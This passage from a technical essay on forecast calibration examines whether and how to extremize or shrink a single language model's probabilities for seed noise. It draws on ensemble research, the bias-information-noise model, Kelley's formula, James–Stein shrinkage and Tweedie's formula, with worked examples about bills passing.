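The pooling argument also explains why Satopää and Ungar measure extremizing from the base rate. In their example, forecasters give a 30% chance of rain in a place where it rains on 20% of days. They must have seen signs of rain, or they would have said 20%. If they saw different signs, pooling those signs should raise the probability further. Multiplying the forecast's distance from the base rate in log-odds by √3 raises it to 39%, while multiplying its distance from 50% by the same factor lowers it to 19%.

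The usual formula is safe when the base rate is near 50%, or when the forecast is above both 50% and the base rate or below both. Baron and colleagues used it on questions where forecasters gave probabilities for both "yes" and "no", which makes 50% a more natural centre. But with a base rate of 30%, the formula would lower a bill's forecast from 40% to 33%, whereas measuring from the base rate would raise it to 48%.

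This part of the research does apply to a single model, because shrinking a probability, like extremizing it, requires a centre. Moving a probability of 40% toward 50% raises it, while moving it toward a 30% base rate lowers it, so a model using the right factor with the wrong centre could move its answer in the wrong direction.

### Where the square root of 3 comes from

The factor √3, which improved AIA Forecaster's averages and worsened GPT-5.1's forecasts, is less universal than it looks. It comes from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), which treats aggregation as a game against an opponent. Each of k experts reports the expected value of some quantity given her own evidence. An aggregator who knows the prior, meaning the expected value before anyone has evidence, averages the reports and multiplies the average's distance from the prior by a factor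 d. The opponent then chooses what the experts know to make this rule perform as badly as possible in squared error.

If the opponent could choose anything, no rule would help. Suppose that two experts each see the result of a separate coin toss, and the question is whether the two results differ. Each expert can only say 50%, and so can the aggregator, although together the experts know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call projective substitutes. Roughly, it requires that a further piece of evidence be worth less the more one already knows. Under that condition, they prove their performance guarantee with the factor

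d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

The table compares this factor with the best factors in two simple cases. In one, the quantity is the sum of k independent pieces of evidence and each expert has one piece. In the other, all the experts have the same evidence.

| Number of experts | Factor from the formula | Best factor if evidence is separate | Best factor if evidence is identical |
|---|---|---|---|
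| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.71 | 50 | 1 |

As the number of experts grows, the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. The factor is a compromise for an aggregator who doesn't know how much the experts' evidence overlaps. With five experts, extremizing this way guarantees 41% of the improvement over the prior that would come from fully pooling their evidence. A plain average guarantees 34%, and picking one expert at random guarantees 20%.

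For one expert, the formula gives a factor of exactly 1, so it leaves a single model's log-odds unchanged. Multiplying them by √3 would wrongly apply the formula's value for a very large crowd. The derivation also assumes that every expert uses her evidence perfectly, so it doesn't account for seed noise, which could only push the right factor for a single model below 1.

Even for crowds, a factor that guards against the worst case may not give the best results in ordinary cases. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested the factor on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events. Sevilla gave recent forecasts more weight and applied the factor to log-odds, which goes beyond the theorem.

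| Method of combining the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 |
| Average of log-odds, extremized away from 50% | 0.111 |
| Average of log-odds, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 |

The 36% in the last row is the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Extremizing from 50% improved the score, and moving the centre to this base rate improved it by the same amount again. Sevilla points out that the comparison somewhat favours the base rate, because nobody knew the exact share before the questions resolved. A factor of 1.55, fitted to the same questions with 50% as the centre, did no better than the theoretical factor.

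These are good results for a number nobody tuned to the data, but every row combines many people's forecasts, so the test provides no evidence about extremizing one forecaster's probabilities. Neyman, who helped prove the theorem, commented on the post that closer agreement among forecasters probably calls for less extremizing, since it suggests they know the same things. According to Sevilla, Neyman also thought the factor should ultimately come from data.

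### When an average should be less extreme

Some averages should move toward the base rate. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, call this anti-extremizing and trace it partly to information that the experts share but the person combining their forecasts doesn't have.

In one of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default on a loan. Both start at 50%, and each learns what happened to two earlier borrowers, one of whom is the same for both experts. After seeing n borrowers, an expert's probability of default is (defaults + 1)/(n + 2). The first expert saw two defaults and says 75%, and the second saw one default and one repayment and says 50%, so their average is 62.5%.

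Someone who knows this set-up can infer that the shared borrower defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults, and that the borrower seen only by the second expert repaid. Together the experts saw three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, so the right answer is 60%. The average was too high because it counted the shared borrower's default twice. If both experts had said 75%, that would mean all three borrowers had defaulted, and the right answer would have been 80%, which is further from 50% than the average.

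The published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that the method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. The earlier paper's tests combined three kinds of machine-learning model, all trained on the same records of loans or used cars. Such models resemble repeated training runs of a single model more closely than a crowd of volunteers does, but they differ in design as well as in their random choices.

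These results don't support shrinking a lone model's credences. The average in the loan example moves inward because it double-counts shared evidence, and a single forecast can't double-count in that way. Lichtendahl and colleagues build their method on the condition that someone who hears from only one calibrated expert should adopt that expert's probability unchanged. If the expert isn't calibrated, they recommend recalibrating her forecasts before combining them with anyone else's. So under their method, the direction of the correction for a single model depends only on its calibration.

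### A model that holds back

The best argument for extremizing a single model's forecasts is that the model may resemble the individual forecasters Baron and colleagues describe. A model that learns to forecast from scored outcomes will learn to give moderate answers when it has little evidence. Its 60% may therefore be a moderated version of a stronger forecast, which multiplying by 1/c would recover. The results for medians seem to support this argument, because extremizing the median still improved the score even though, with an odd number of forecasters, the median is one person's unaltered forecast.

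The median forecast carries extra information because of its position. If the median is 60%, half of the other forecasters, many with different evidence, gave at least 60%, which is a reason to think the pooled evidence supports more than 60%. A forecast of 60% from a randomly chosen forecaster gives no such reason, and neither does one from a single model.

Holding back is also not necessarily an error. Baron and colleagues say that forecasters who do it can be well calibrated individually, and the coin example shows why. A forecaster who has seen one flip come up heads says 67%. A second flip would come up heads five times out of six, raising her probability to 80%, and otherwise her probability would fall to zero. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 67%, so her answer already allows for both. If she said 80% after one flip, she would be counting on a second head that she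 hasn't seen, and her expected Brier score would worsen from 0.222 to 0.240.

Each forecaster in a crowd gives a more cautious probability to allow for evidence they haven't seen. Other members have that evidence, so combining their forecasts can justify undoing the caution. A single model that multiplies its log-odds by 1/c removes its allowance for missing evidence without gaining any of that evidence.

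The model may keep its probabilities too close to 50%. Baron and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether their forecasters held back by the right amount, and nobody can tell this about a model whose forecasts haven't been checked against outcomes. If 75% of the events that the model puts at 60% happen, it should extremize. This would correct for hedging, a separate reason to extremize that doesn't depend on what any crowd knows.

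A lone model can also make an aggregator's mistake within its own reasoning. Suppose it reads five analysts who each started from the 30% base rate, found separate evidence, and gave the bill 60%. If the model averages their forecasts and answers 60%, it ignores most of their combined evidence. It should instead combine that evidence, which would put its forecast for the bill well above 60%. Extremizing all of its credences would be a poor substitute, because that would also change answers it reached without averaging anyone's opinion.

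## Whether disagreement between seeds is only noise

Whether siblings differ only by accident depends on what each model learns from the training text, as well as on the text being the same. So far we have mostly assumed that their differences are accidental, because they train on the same text.

### Shared evidence and different readings

The premise is that, given the question, the seed is independent of the outcome:

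P(bill passes | question, seed) = P(bill passes | question)

Here "question" covers everything the siblings share, including the training text. The premise is true because a program picks the seed without any information about the bill. So a reasoner who had already extracted everything relevant from the training text would learn nothing more about the bill from any number of siblings.

A single model has only what its own training run extracted from the data, and a run with a different seed may have extracted something else. The second model has no additional evidence, but it may have drawn better conclusions from the same data. Similarly, two auditors who examine the same receipts, one checking dates and the other signatures, can together find a fraud that neither would have found alone.

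*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about people. In one data set, 416 undergraduates guessed the weights of 20 people in photographs. All the students saw the same pictures, but each could rely on different parts of them. A method that attributed the differences between guesses to differences in information combined the guesses more accurately than methods that attributed them to measurement error. However, the method assumes there is no noise, so its success shows only that information explains some of the differences.

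Suppose that the news coverage of each bill contains two clues, the committee vote and the party leaders' statements. The committee vote is favourable for 40% of bills. Those bills pass 60% of the time and the others 10% of the time, so 30% of all bills pass. The same figures apply to the leaders' statements, and the two clues are independent given whether the bill passes. Half of the seeds produce models that use only the committee vote, and half produce models that use only the statements.

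Each of these models is calibrated. When both clues are favourable, they all give the bill a 60% chance of passing, but 84% of such bills pass. The reliability ratio R for this recipe is 0.64.

Suppose a second recipe has the same R, but its siblings all use the same evidence and differ only by random error around a calibrated seed average. The table shows the right credence under each recipe. The figures for random error come from the straight-line correction.

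| Known answers | Siblings differ by random error | Siblings use different clues |
|---|---|---|
| One model gives 60% | 49% | 60% |
| Two siblings both give 60% | 53% | 69% |
| Very many siblings average 60% | 60% | 84% |

Agreement among sibling models can justify going beyond 60% if they use different clues, but if they differ by random error, it can at most restore confidence in the 60%. The seed is independent of the outcome under both kinds of recipe, so we can't infer from that independence which kind produced a given model.

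### Features that one seed learns and another misses

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) argues that image classifiers behave much like models whose random seed determines which clue they rely on. Suppose a network must tell cars from cats, and either wheels or headlights are enough to identify a car. Both features are visible in 80% of car pictures, only the wheels in 10%, and only the headlights in the other 10%. A car picture may also contain a faint trace of a cat feature, such as a headlight that resembles a cat's eye.

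The random starting weights determine whether the network first learns to detect wheels or headlights. If it learns wheels first, it classifies 90% of the training cars correctly, and those pictures stop having much influence on training. The remaining 10% are too few to teach it about headlights, so it memorizes them individually, using incidental details. It ends up classifying all of the training pictures correctly, but only 90% of new ones.

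When a picture shows only a car's headlights, a sibling that learned headlights responds strongly while the first network hardly responds, so their average is right. With ten networks, the chance that all of them learned the same car feature is 1 in 512. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this result for a simple kind of network and for data with this structure.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested larger networks on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Ten networks that differed only in their seeds individually averaged 71.7% accuracy, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%. They then trained a new network of the same size to match the averaged outputs on the same training pictures, a technique called distillation, and it reached 73.7%. It must have learned more from those pictures than the original networks typically did.

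Other parts of their case are weaker. They infer that averaging does more than compensate for badly trained networks, because the ten networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. That is fair, but Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks were also nearly equal in quality, and their errors on different images looked like independent coin flips. Averaging would improve accuracy there too, as long as most networks usually got each image right.

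A better argument comes from their experiments on artificial data drawn from bell curves, which lacks the redundant features of photographs. Accuracy varied more between seeds than on CIFAR-100, yet averaging generally didn't improve it. With one type of network, a single model scored 67.7% and the average of several scored 65.1%. So disagreement between seeds isn't enough to make averaging useful, and the structure of the data also matters.

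Language models show a pattern that fits this account. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that shared the early part of a training run and then continued separately with different data orders. By their fitted formula, sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement between fully independent runs, and sharing only the first tenth removes about 31%. One would expect this if models settle early on which features to use, but it might also happen because small early differences of any kind grow during training.

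In another experiment, rewarding models for disagreeing with each other increased disagreement but made the individual models worse, which cancelled most of the extra benefit from averaging. Disagreement that developers create on purpose evidently doesn't have to contain a better reading of the data.

### Whether a larger model would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) present the main challenge to the value of siblings in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They compared an average of four image classifiers with one network four times as wide. The two had nearly the same Brier score and improved on a single small network on largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on images from a newer collection, about what one would expect between two different averages of equal quality.

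Abe and colleagues also found that sibling networks disagree more on unfamiliar images, almost entirely because each network is less certain about those images. Among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, siblings disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. A single classifier's uncertainty would therefore already give much of the information that the disagreement would.

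*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives a mathematical case where the match is exact. Each model has a fixed set of random features, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. If each model has more features than training examples and training includes no penalty for large weights, the average of infinitely many models gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between the models is then the expected squared distance between one model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's.

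But the features in these models never change during training, while Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation depends on which features a network learns. In their own experiments, training ten models jointly as one large model worked better than training them separately and averaging when the features were fixed, but much worse with ordinary networks, at 68.9% compared with 76.9% for the average.

Even so, one of their comparisons favours Abe and colleagues. An average of ten narrow networks scored 81.1% on CIFAR-100, and one network five times as wide scored 81.5%. But averaging ten of the wide networks raised accuracy to 84.7%, so averaging still helped with wider networks.

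Later work on language models is mixed:

- *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited the training text to 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). Its fitted curves imply that a single model's loss would fall no lower than 3.43 however large the model became, whereas averages of 300-million-parameter models could reach 3.34. An average of just three was already below 3.43. The paper offers Allen-Zhu and Li's account as the explanation. Distilling eight models into one of the same size kept 83% of the benefit.
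- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models on simple stories. On stories about different topics, an average of ordinary siblings did better than a larger model. Forcing the siblings to develop different internal representations, which had helped with images, didn't help here.
- Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most averages still did worse than one larger model with the same total number of parameters. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

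Ravanbakhsh and colleagues explain the narrowing gap by splitting a model's avoidable loss into the part that averaging removes and the part that siblings share, which remains. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the shared part shrinks faster. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size would cut the first part by about 37% and the shared part by about 48%, though the exact figures depend on an uncertain estimate of how much loss is unavoidable. They also found that, for larger models, disagreement between siblings predicted where a much stronger model would do better more accurately than a single model's own uncertainty did. This differs from what Abe and colleagues found for images.

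These results don't show that disagreement between models trained from different seeds is only noise. A larger network might do better because its answers are less erratic or because it learned more features, such as both the wheels and the headlights of a car. Either would produce gains on the same images as averaging. Abe and colleagues show that averaging across seeds may not be the only way to get better predictions. A lone model can't use either method, because it has no other models to average with and no larger version of itself.

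### Bias, information and noise

Separating noise from differences in interpretation requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. The bias-information-noise (BIN) model, introduced by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers in 2021, does this for human forecasters. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) uses the model to explain why combining forecasts works.

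The BIN model imagines adding up every signal, past or future, that affects whether an event happens. The total, Z\*, follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster sees only some of these signals, mixed with irrelevant ones, and has a total Z of her own. Three quantities describe how Z relates to Z\*:

- bias, μ = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information, γ = covariance of Z with Z\*
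- noise, δ = variance of Z − γ

The forecaster acts as if her bias and noise were zero, so she gives the probability

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If μ and δ really are zero, her forecasts are calibrated, and more information makes them more extreme without making them overconfident. Noise also makes forecasts more extreme, but without justification. Suppose the base rate is 50%, γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.25, with no bias. Events that she gives 90% will then happen only 77% of the time. The BIN model also yields a formula for correcting such a forecast.

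In the BIN model, noise can also cause underconfidence if the irrelevant signals are negatively correlated with the relevant ones. Seed noise can only lower a single model's slope, so all the siblings would have to share this kind of underconfidence.

Satopää and colleagues applied the BIN model to four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. For untrained people who worked alone, averaging their probabilities 30 days before each question resolved reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07. Averaging also increased bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, for a net improvement of about 0.05. Much of the added bias was the pull toward 50% that Baron and colleagues described. Converting the probabilities to positions on a bell curve, averaging those, and converting back almost eliminated that bias.

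Simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, largely because it treats every disagreement as noise and can't add one person's information to another's. Satopää and colleagues also tested a more complicated method that tries to separate noise from information. It improved accuracy more than averaging did, and only about half of its improvement came from reducing noise. The rest came from reducing bias and combining information, so the disagreements contained information that averaging couldn't use.

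The more complicated method lost its advantage when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team, and did worse than averaging the forecasts on the bell-curve scale. Teammates had already discussed the questions, so their remaining disagreements were probably almost all noise, but the method still assumed that some of the disagreement reflected different information.

### Where seed differences belong

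Siblings resemble an extreme version of a team in having all the same evidence, but they never exchange readings of it. When one teammate spots a warning in the committee report and mentions it, the others can use it in their own forecasts. Sharing a training set therefore doesn't put siblings in the same position as people who have talked a question through.

In BIN terms, the siblings that use different clues about a bill have information and no noise, even though they often disagree. The siblings that differ by random error have noise, though R is the same for both groups. A real training recipe probably produces a mixture of information and noise, and the right slope for the lone model then depends on the proportions of the two.

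Noise in the BIN model is a wider category than seed noise. An error that raises the forecasts for some bills and lowers them for others counts as noise even if every sibling makes it. If a seed shifts a sibling's forecasts in one direction, that shift counts as bias when the BIN model is fitted to that sibling alone, but looks like noise when it is fitted to many siblings together. A noise estimate from a single model's record would therefore not measure the spread across seeds.

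Turtel and colleagues, including Satopää and Tetlock, applied the BIN model to language models trained with different seeds. They trained a forecaster three times with the Brier score as its reward and three times with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. They treated each seed as a separate expert in the BIN analysis. The average Brier scores were 0.166 and 0.165, a smaller difference than the variation between seeds. But the models trained on the Brier score had more information, which improved their score by about 2.5%, and more noise and bias, which worsened it by slightly more.

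This shows that similar scores can come from different mixtures of information and noise. But the comparison is between two rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement among seeds with the same reward was information. All six runs also started from the same pretrained model and trained only a small set of added weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this kind of training produces much less disagreement than separate pretraining, so most of the differences in what siblings can learn may be missing from these runs.

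### Why the lone model still can't extremize

If siblings do use the evidence differently, they would be more useful to a developer than noisy copies, and their average might need extremizing. In the example with two clues, the best linear correction for the seed average has a slope of 1.56, which raises 60% to 77%. One would expect this from Satopää and Ungar's theorem when calibrated forecasts differ.

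The single model is like the forecaster who has seen only one coin flip. Suppose it uses only the committee vote and gives 60% to 100 bills. The leaders' statements are favourable for about 57 of them, of which 84% pass, and unfavourable for the other 43, of which 28% pass. The model can't separate the two groups using the committee vote alone. Raising every 60% to 84% would worsen its Brier score on these bills by about 0.058.

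Shrinking would also be a mistake here, though a smaller one. Using R as the slope would lower 60% to 49% and worsen the score by about 0.011. So different readings weaken the case for using R on a single model, but they are not a reason to extremize.

They also don't guarantee that the lone model is calibrated. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, a network memorizes the training examples that its features don't explain, and a network that gets every training example right may become overconfident. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that the models that worked best when averaged had trained for longer and with less protection against overfitting than the models that worked best alone. A model trained for averaging may still need to shrink its credences when used alone, like Fredsgaard and Schmidt's jointly tuned models.

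A single model may be able to recover some of what it missed by rereading the evidence. If the news coverage is available, it can look for what the party leaders said and forecast again. This could raise or lower the 60%, depending on the statements, whereas extremizing would always raise it. Rereading will help only if training taught the model how to predict a vote from such statements.

Developers can also use distillation to teach one model some of what its siblings learned. When Allen-Zhu and Li distilled their ten networks into ten new ones, averaging the new networks raised accuracy by only 2.0 points, compared with 5.2 for the originals. A single distilled model has probably already learned part of what its siblings would have added, so a spread measured on ordinary training runs may be too large for it.

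## Computing the corrected credence

Suppose the seed average is calibrated, so that seed noise is the only thing to correct in a single model's credence. The right correction then depends on the credence the model gave, the size of the seed noise, and how much seed averages vary from question to question. The further the model's credence is from most seed averages, the further seed noise has probably moved it.

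### Kelley's formula

The simplest correction is a straight line with slope R:

corrected credence = base rate + R × (credence − base rate)

Educational testers use the same formula to estimate a student's true score, which is the student's average over many equivalent tests. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, attributes the formula to a 1947 statistics textbook by Kelley. The seed average corresponds to the true score, and R corresponds to the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. The formula leaves every credence unchanged when R is 1 and replaces every credence with the base rate when R is 0. Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias*, describe its use on the proportion of test questions a student gets right, which, like a credence, lies between 0 and 1.

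A coin game in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) shows why the formula works. A researcher flips a coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability that both flips are heads. The forecaster hears the results of two flips but doesn't know that only one of them belongs to the game. She says 100% if she hears two heads and 0% otherwise. The variance of her forecasts is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 reflects the flip that counts, so R is one third. With a base rate of 25%, Kelley's formula turns her 100% into 50% and her 0% into 17%. Both are exactly right. When she hears two heads, for example, one of the game's flips is heads and the other is unknown, so the chance that both are heads is 50%.

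Brennan objects that the formula gives biased estimates. Suppose a bill has a seed average of 90%, a base rate of 30% and an R of 0.75. Siblings' raw answers to that bill average 90%, but their corrected answers average 75%, which is 15 points too low. The objection is correct about that bill, but a lone model has only its own answer, not the seed average. Among all the bills to which it gives 90%, the seed averages have a mean of 75%. Raw credences are right on average across siblings' answers to one bill, but a lone model needs the corrected ones because they are right on average across all the bills to which it gives the same answer.

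A more practical problem is that the line rules out extreme credences. With these figures, no corrected credence can be above 82.5% or below 7.5%, even if every sibling would give a bill 99.9%. Siblings usually differ by fewer percentage points near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so a single R corrects extreme credences too much.

### The same correction in log-odds

Log-odds have no end points, so they avoid the ceiling. Suppose the seed averages of different bills, in log-odds, follow a bell curve with centre M and standard deviation τ, and the seed adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. For a reading of x, the seed average then follows a bell curve with

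mean m = M + R(x − M), where R = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

variance s² = Rσ²

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives this from Bayes' rule. Here R is the share of the variance in log-odds that isn't noise, so its value will differ from the R for the same model's probabilities. The "seed average" is now the average of the siblings' log-odds, converted back to a probability, and this is the number assumed to be calibrated.

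In the running example, suppose the centre is 30%, which is −0.85 in log-odds, and τ is 1.5. The reading of 90% is 2.20 in log-odds, which is 3.04 above the centre.

If the seed noise is 0.5, R is 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. Multiplying 3.04 by 0.9 gives 2.74, so m is 1.89, which corresponds to a credence of 87%. If the noise is 1.0, R falls to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, and m falls to 1.26, which corresponds to 78%.

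One more step remains, because the lone model still doesn't know the bill's seed average. In the noisier case, s is 0.83, so the seed average could easily be one standard deviation below 78%, at 61%, or one above, at 89%. The low possibility is 17 points down and the high one only 11 points up. Bills in this position therefore pass less than 78% of the time. Averaging the probability over the whole bell curve gives about 75%. A common shortcut comes very close:

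corrected log-odds ≈ m / √(1 + πs²/8)

In the quieter case, s is only 0.47, and averaging lowers 87% to 86%.

The correction should include this step because the right answer here varies from bill to bill, whereas for crowd averages the same curvature was a distortion to undo.

| Reading | Corrected, seed noise 0.5 | Corrected, seed noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95% | 87% |
| 90% | 86% | 75% |
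| 60% | 57% | 50% |
| 30% | 31% | 32% |
| 10% | 12% | 17% |

The 30% row moves even though it is already at the centre, because averaging pulls probabilities toward 50%.

The averaging step is right for squared error, but another way of scoring would need a different step. *Irrational Exuberance* (James, Radchenko and Rava, 2019) penalizes error relative to the estimated risk, to protect investors and patients from risks that look smaller than they are. For an estimate above 50%, its rule also subtracts the remaining variance of the probability divided by one minus the estimate. In the noisier case, that would lower the estimate for the bill from 75% to 67%. A model graded by the Brier score should stop at 75%, because the extra subtraction would worsen its average score on such bills by about 0.007.

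### Which centre to use

Shifting the centre by some distance in log-odds shifts m by (1 − R) times that distance. An error in the centre therefore puts m off by a tenth of that error when the noise is 0.5, and by almost a third when the noise is 1.0.

Correcting toward the wrong reference class can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the 90% bill is a government bill, and the seed averages of government bills centre on 80% with the same spread of 1.5. With noise of 1.0, the right correction is to 85%. A model that used the 30% centre for bills in general would go down to 75%. Compared with answering 85%, this raises the average Brier score on such bills by about 0.010, while leaving the estimate at 90% raises it by about 0.003.

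Correcting toward the general centre can also move a credence in the wrong direction. If the model gives a government bill 60%, correcting toward the general centre lowers this to 50%, but correcting toward the centre for government bills raises it to 65%. Thorndike (1942) described this effect in schools. Twelfth graders who score above the mean of ninth and twelfth graders combined, but below the mean of their own grade, tend to score higher on a second test. Wainer (2000) illustrates it with two groups of test takers with different means and a score midway between them. Kelley's formula lowers that score for a member of the weaker group and raises it for a member of the stronger one.

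That seems unfair to students, and it is awkward for bills too. Brennan points out that a person has one corrected score for each group they belong to. A bill might be a government bill, a tax bill and an election-year bill, and each class has its own centre. Narrow classes have better centres but fewer members to estimate them from. Bills within a narrow class also vary less, which lowers R. If government bills had a spread of 1.0 instead of 1.5, noise of 1.0 would make R 0.5.

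Regression avoids having to pick one class. *The Best Linear Predictor for True Score From a Direct Estimate* extends Kelley's formula to shrink an estimate toward a prediction from everything known about the case. In an example from the chapter on the James–Stein estimator, doctors measured the kidney function of 157 volunteers and found that it declined with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the fitted line for that age was at −1.46. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chapter's formula keeps 70% of the distance from the line, giving an estimate of −0.45. Without knowing any outcomes, a lone model could likewise fit a line to its own log-odds on many bills, using the sponsor, the size of the majority and so on, and shrink each reading toward the line.

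The centre in log-odds also differs slightly from the base rate. If seed averages centre on 30% with a log-odds spread of 1.5, about 35% of the bills pass, because the long upper tail raises the average probability. For 30% to pass, the centre has to be about 24%. In the noisier case, using this centre only lowers the corrected value of a 90% credence from 75% to 74%, but the difference would matter more for rare events.

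Real forecasts provide a little evidence about which centre to use. Yuan and colleagues improved GPT-5.1's forecasts by 1.2% when they shrank them toward zero, and by 0.9% when they shrank them toward the mean of each cluster of related questions. Zero is not a sensible base rate, so the cluster means were probably a poor centre. The comparison is loose because the two versions also calculated the amount of shrinkage differently.

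### Estimating R from the model's own answers

The formulas need τ, the spread of the seed averages, which a single model can't observe. It can estimate τ² by computing the variance of its own log-odds across many bills, which is τ² + σ², and subtracting the noise variance σ². Empirical Bayes methods use the same idea to estimate the distribution of true values from noisy readings.

The James–Stein estimator is the best-known example. For N readings with noise of a known size, and with their mean as the centre, it uses

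R = 1 − (N − 3)σ² / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

If a model's log-odds on 100 bills have a sum of squares of 325 and the noise is 1.0, R is 0.70. If the noise is only 0.5, the same answers give 0.93. Estimating R adds little error with this many questions. By the chapter's formula for a known centre, it adds about 1% to the squared error with 100 bills and the spreads used here, compared with about 20% with ten cases whose true values vary as much as the noise.

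The best-known demonstration uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early averages cut the total squared prediction error by 72%. The estimated R was about 0.21, so most of the early differences between players were due to luck.

James and Stein's theorem applies only to the total error, not to the error in each case, and it requires at least four cases when the centre is estimated from the data. Roberto Clemente, the top batter, had hit 0.400. The formula lowered his estimate to 0.294, but he hit 0.346 over the rest of the season. In a simulation with nine ordinary cases and one outlier, shrinking reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the outlier's error.

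One compromise is to cap the move at one standard deviation of the noise. In the baseball data, this would have left Clemente at 0.334 and lost only about 10% of the overall advantage. For a single model with noise of 1.0, the cap hardly matters at 90%, where m is 0.94 below the reading. But a reading of 99% would fall to 97% instead of 95%, before averaging. The cap seems sensible when some of a model's near-certain answers may belong to a different class of question.

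The theorem also applies to squared error on the scale used for shrinking, so lower error in log-odds doesn't ensure a better Brier score. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, shrinking in log-odds made the score worse, which may be partly because they assumed equal noise for all the questions in a cluster. An answer that varies between 1% and 3% from run to run moves by 1.1 in log-odds, while one that varies between 40% and 60% moves by 0.8. Near-certain questions can therefore dominate the noise estimate and cause too much shrinkage on the other questions.

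### The noise-aware forecast in the BIN model

The BIN model of bias, information and noise leads to a similar correction, but on the bell-curve scale, which makes the averaging step automatic. Suppose there is no bias and the base rate is 50%. As before, a forecaster who sees a signal total Z and is unaware of her noise says

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

To allow for noise, she needs the distribution of Z\* given Z, where Z\* is the full total that decides the event. The two have covariance γ, and Z has variance γ + δ, so the best prediction of Z\* is Z multiplied by γ/(γ + δ). Observing Z removes γ²/(γ + δ) of the variance of Z\*, which started at 1. The probability that Z\* is above zero is therefore

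p = Φ( [γ/(γ + δ)] Z / √(1 − γ²/(γ + δ)) )

Let information γ be 0.4, noise δ be 0.1 and the signal Z be 0.8. The unaware forecaster divides 0.8 by √0.6, gets 1.03, and says 85%. The aware forecaster first multiplies the signal by 0.4/0.5, which shrinks it to 0.64. If she still divided by √0.6, she would say 80%. But the noise also leaves her knowing less about Z\*, which raises the remaining variance from 0.6 to 0.68. She therefore divides 0.64 by √0.68, gets 0.78, and says 78%.

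A single model can apply this to a credence, since Z is √(1 − γ) times the credence's position on the bell curve. When the base rate isn't 50%, the correction shrinks the credence's position toward the base rate's. With the same γ and δ and a base rate of 30%, a credence of 90% becomes 80%.

Satopää and colleagues note that the aware forecaster's answers have the same distribution as those of a noise-free forecaster with less information (here, 0.32 instead of 0.4), so the forecasts alone can't show which kind of forecaster made them. A δ fitted to a model's record therefore measures only the noise the model hasn't already allowed for. Siblings that had all learned to allow for their noise would still disagree with each other, so a δ taken from the cross-seed spread could be far too large for them.

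### When the correction points outward

All the corrections so far assume that seed averages cluster around one centre. Tweedie's formula drops that assumption. According to the abstract of Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Robbins first reported it in 1956. For a reading x with bell-curve noise,

corrected log-odds = x + σ² × (slope of the log density at x)

The density is the height of a smoothed histogram of the model's own log-odds across many questions. If the histogram is rising at the reading x, more questions lie just above x than just below it, so noise more likely pushed this reading down than up, and the correction is upward. If the histogram is falling, the correction is downward. For the single bell curve in the running example, with noise of 1.0, the slope of the log density at 90% is −3.04/3.25, or −0.94. Adding this to 2.20 gives 1.26, the same answer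 as before.

Now suppose the questions are of two equally common kinds, with true log-odds clustered around −3 and +3 (about 5% and 95%), each with a standard deviation of 1. The base rate is then 50%, but few questions have a true probability near 50%. Seed noise also has a standard deviation of 1.

| Reading | Slope of the log density | Corrected | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +0.34 | 63% | 60% |
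| 73% | +0.86 | 87% | 83% |
| 95% | +0.03 | 95% | 94% |
| 99.3% | −0.98 | 98.2% | 97.7% |

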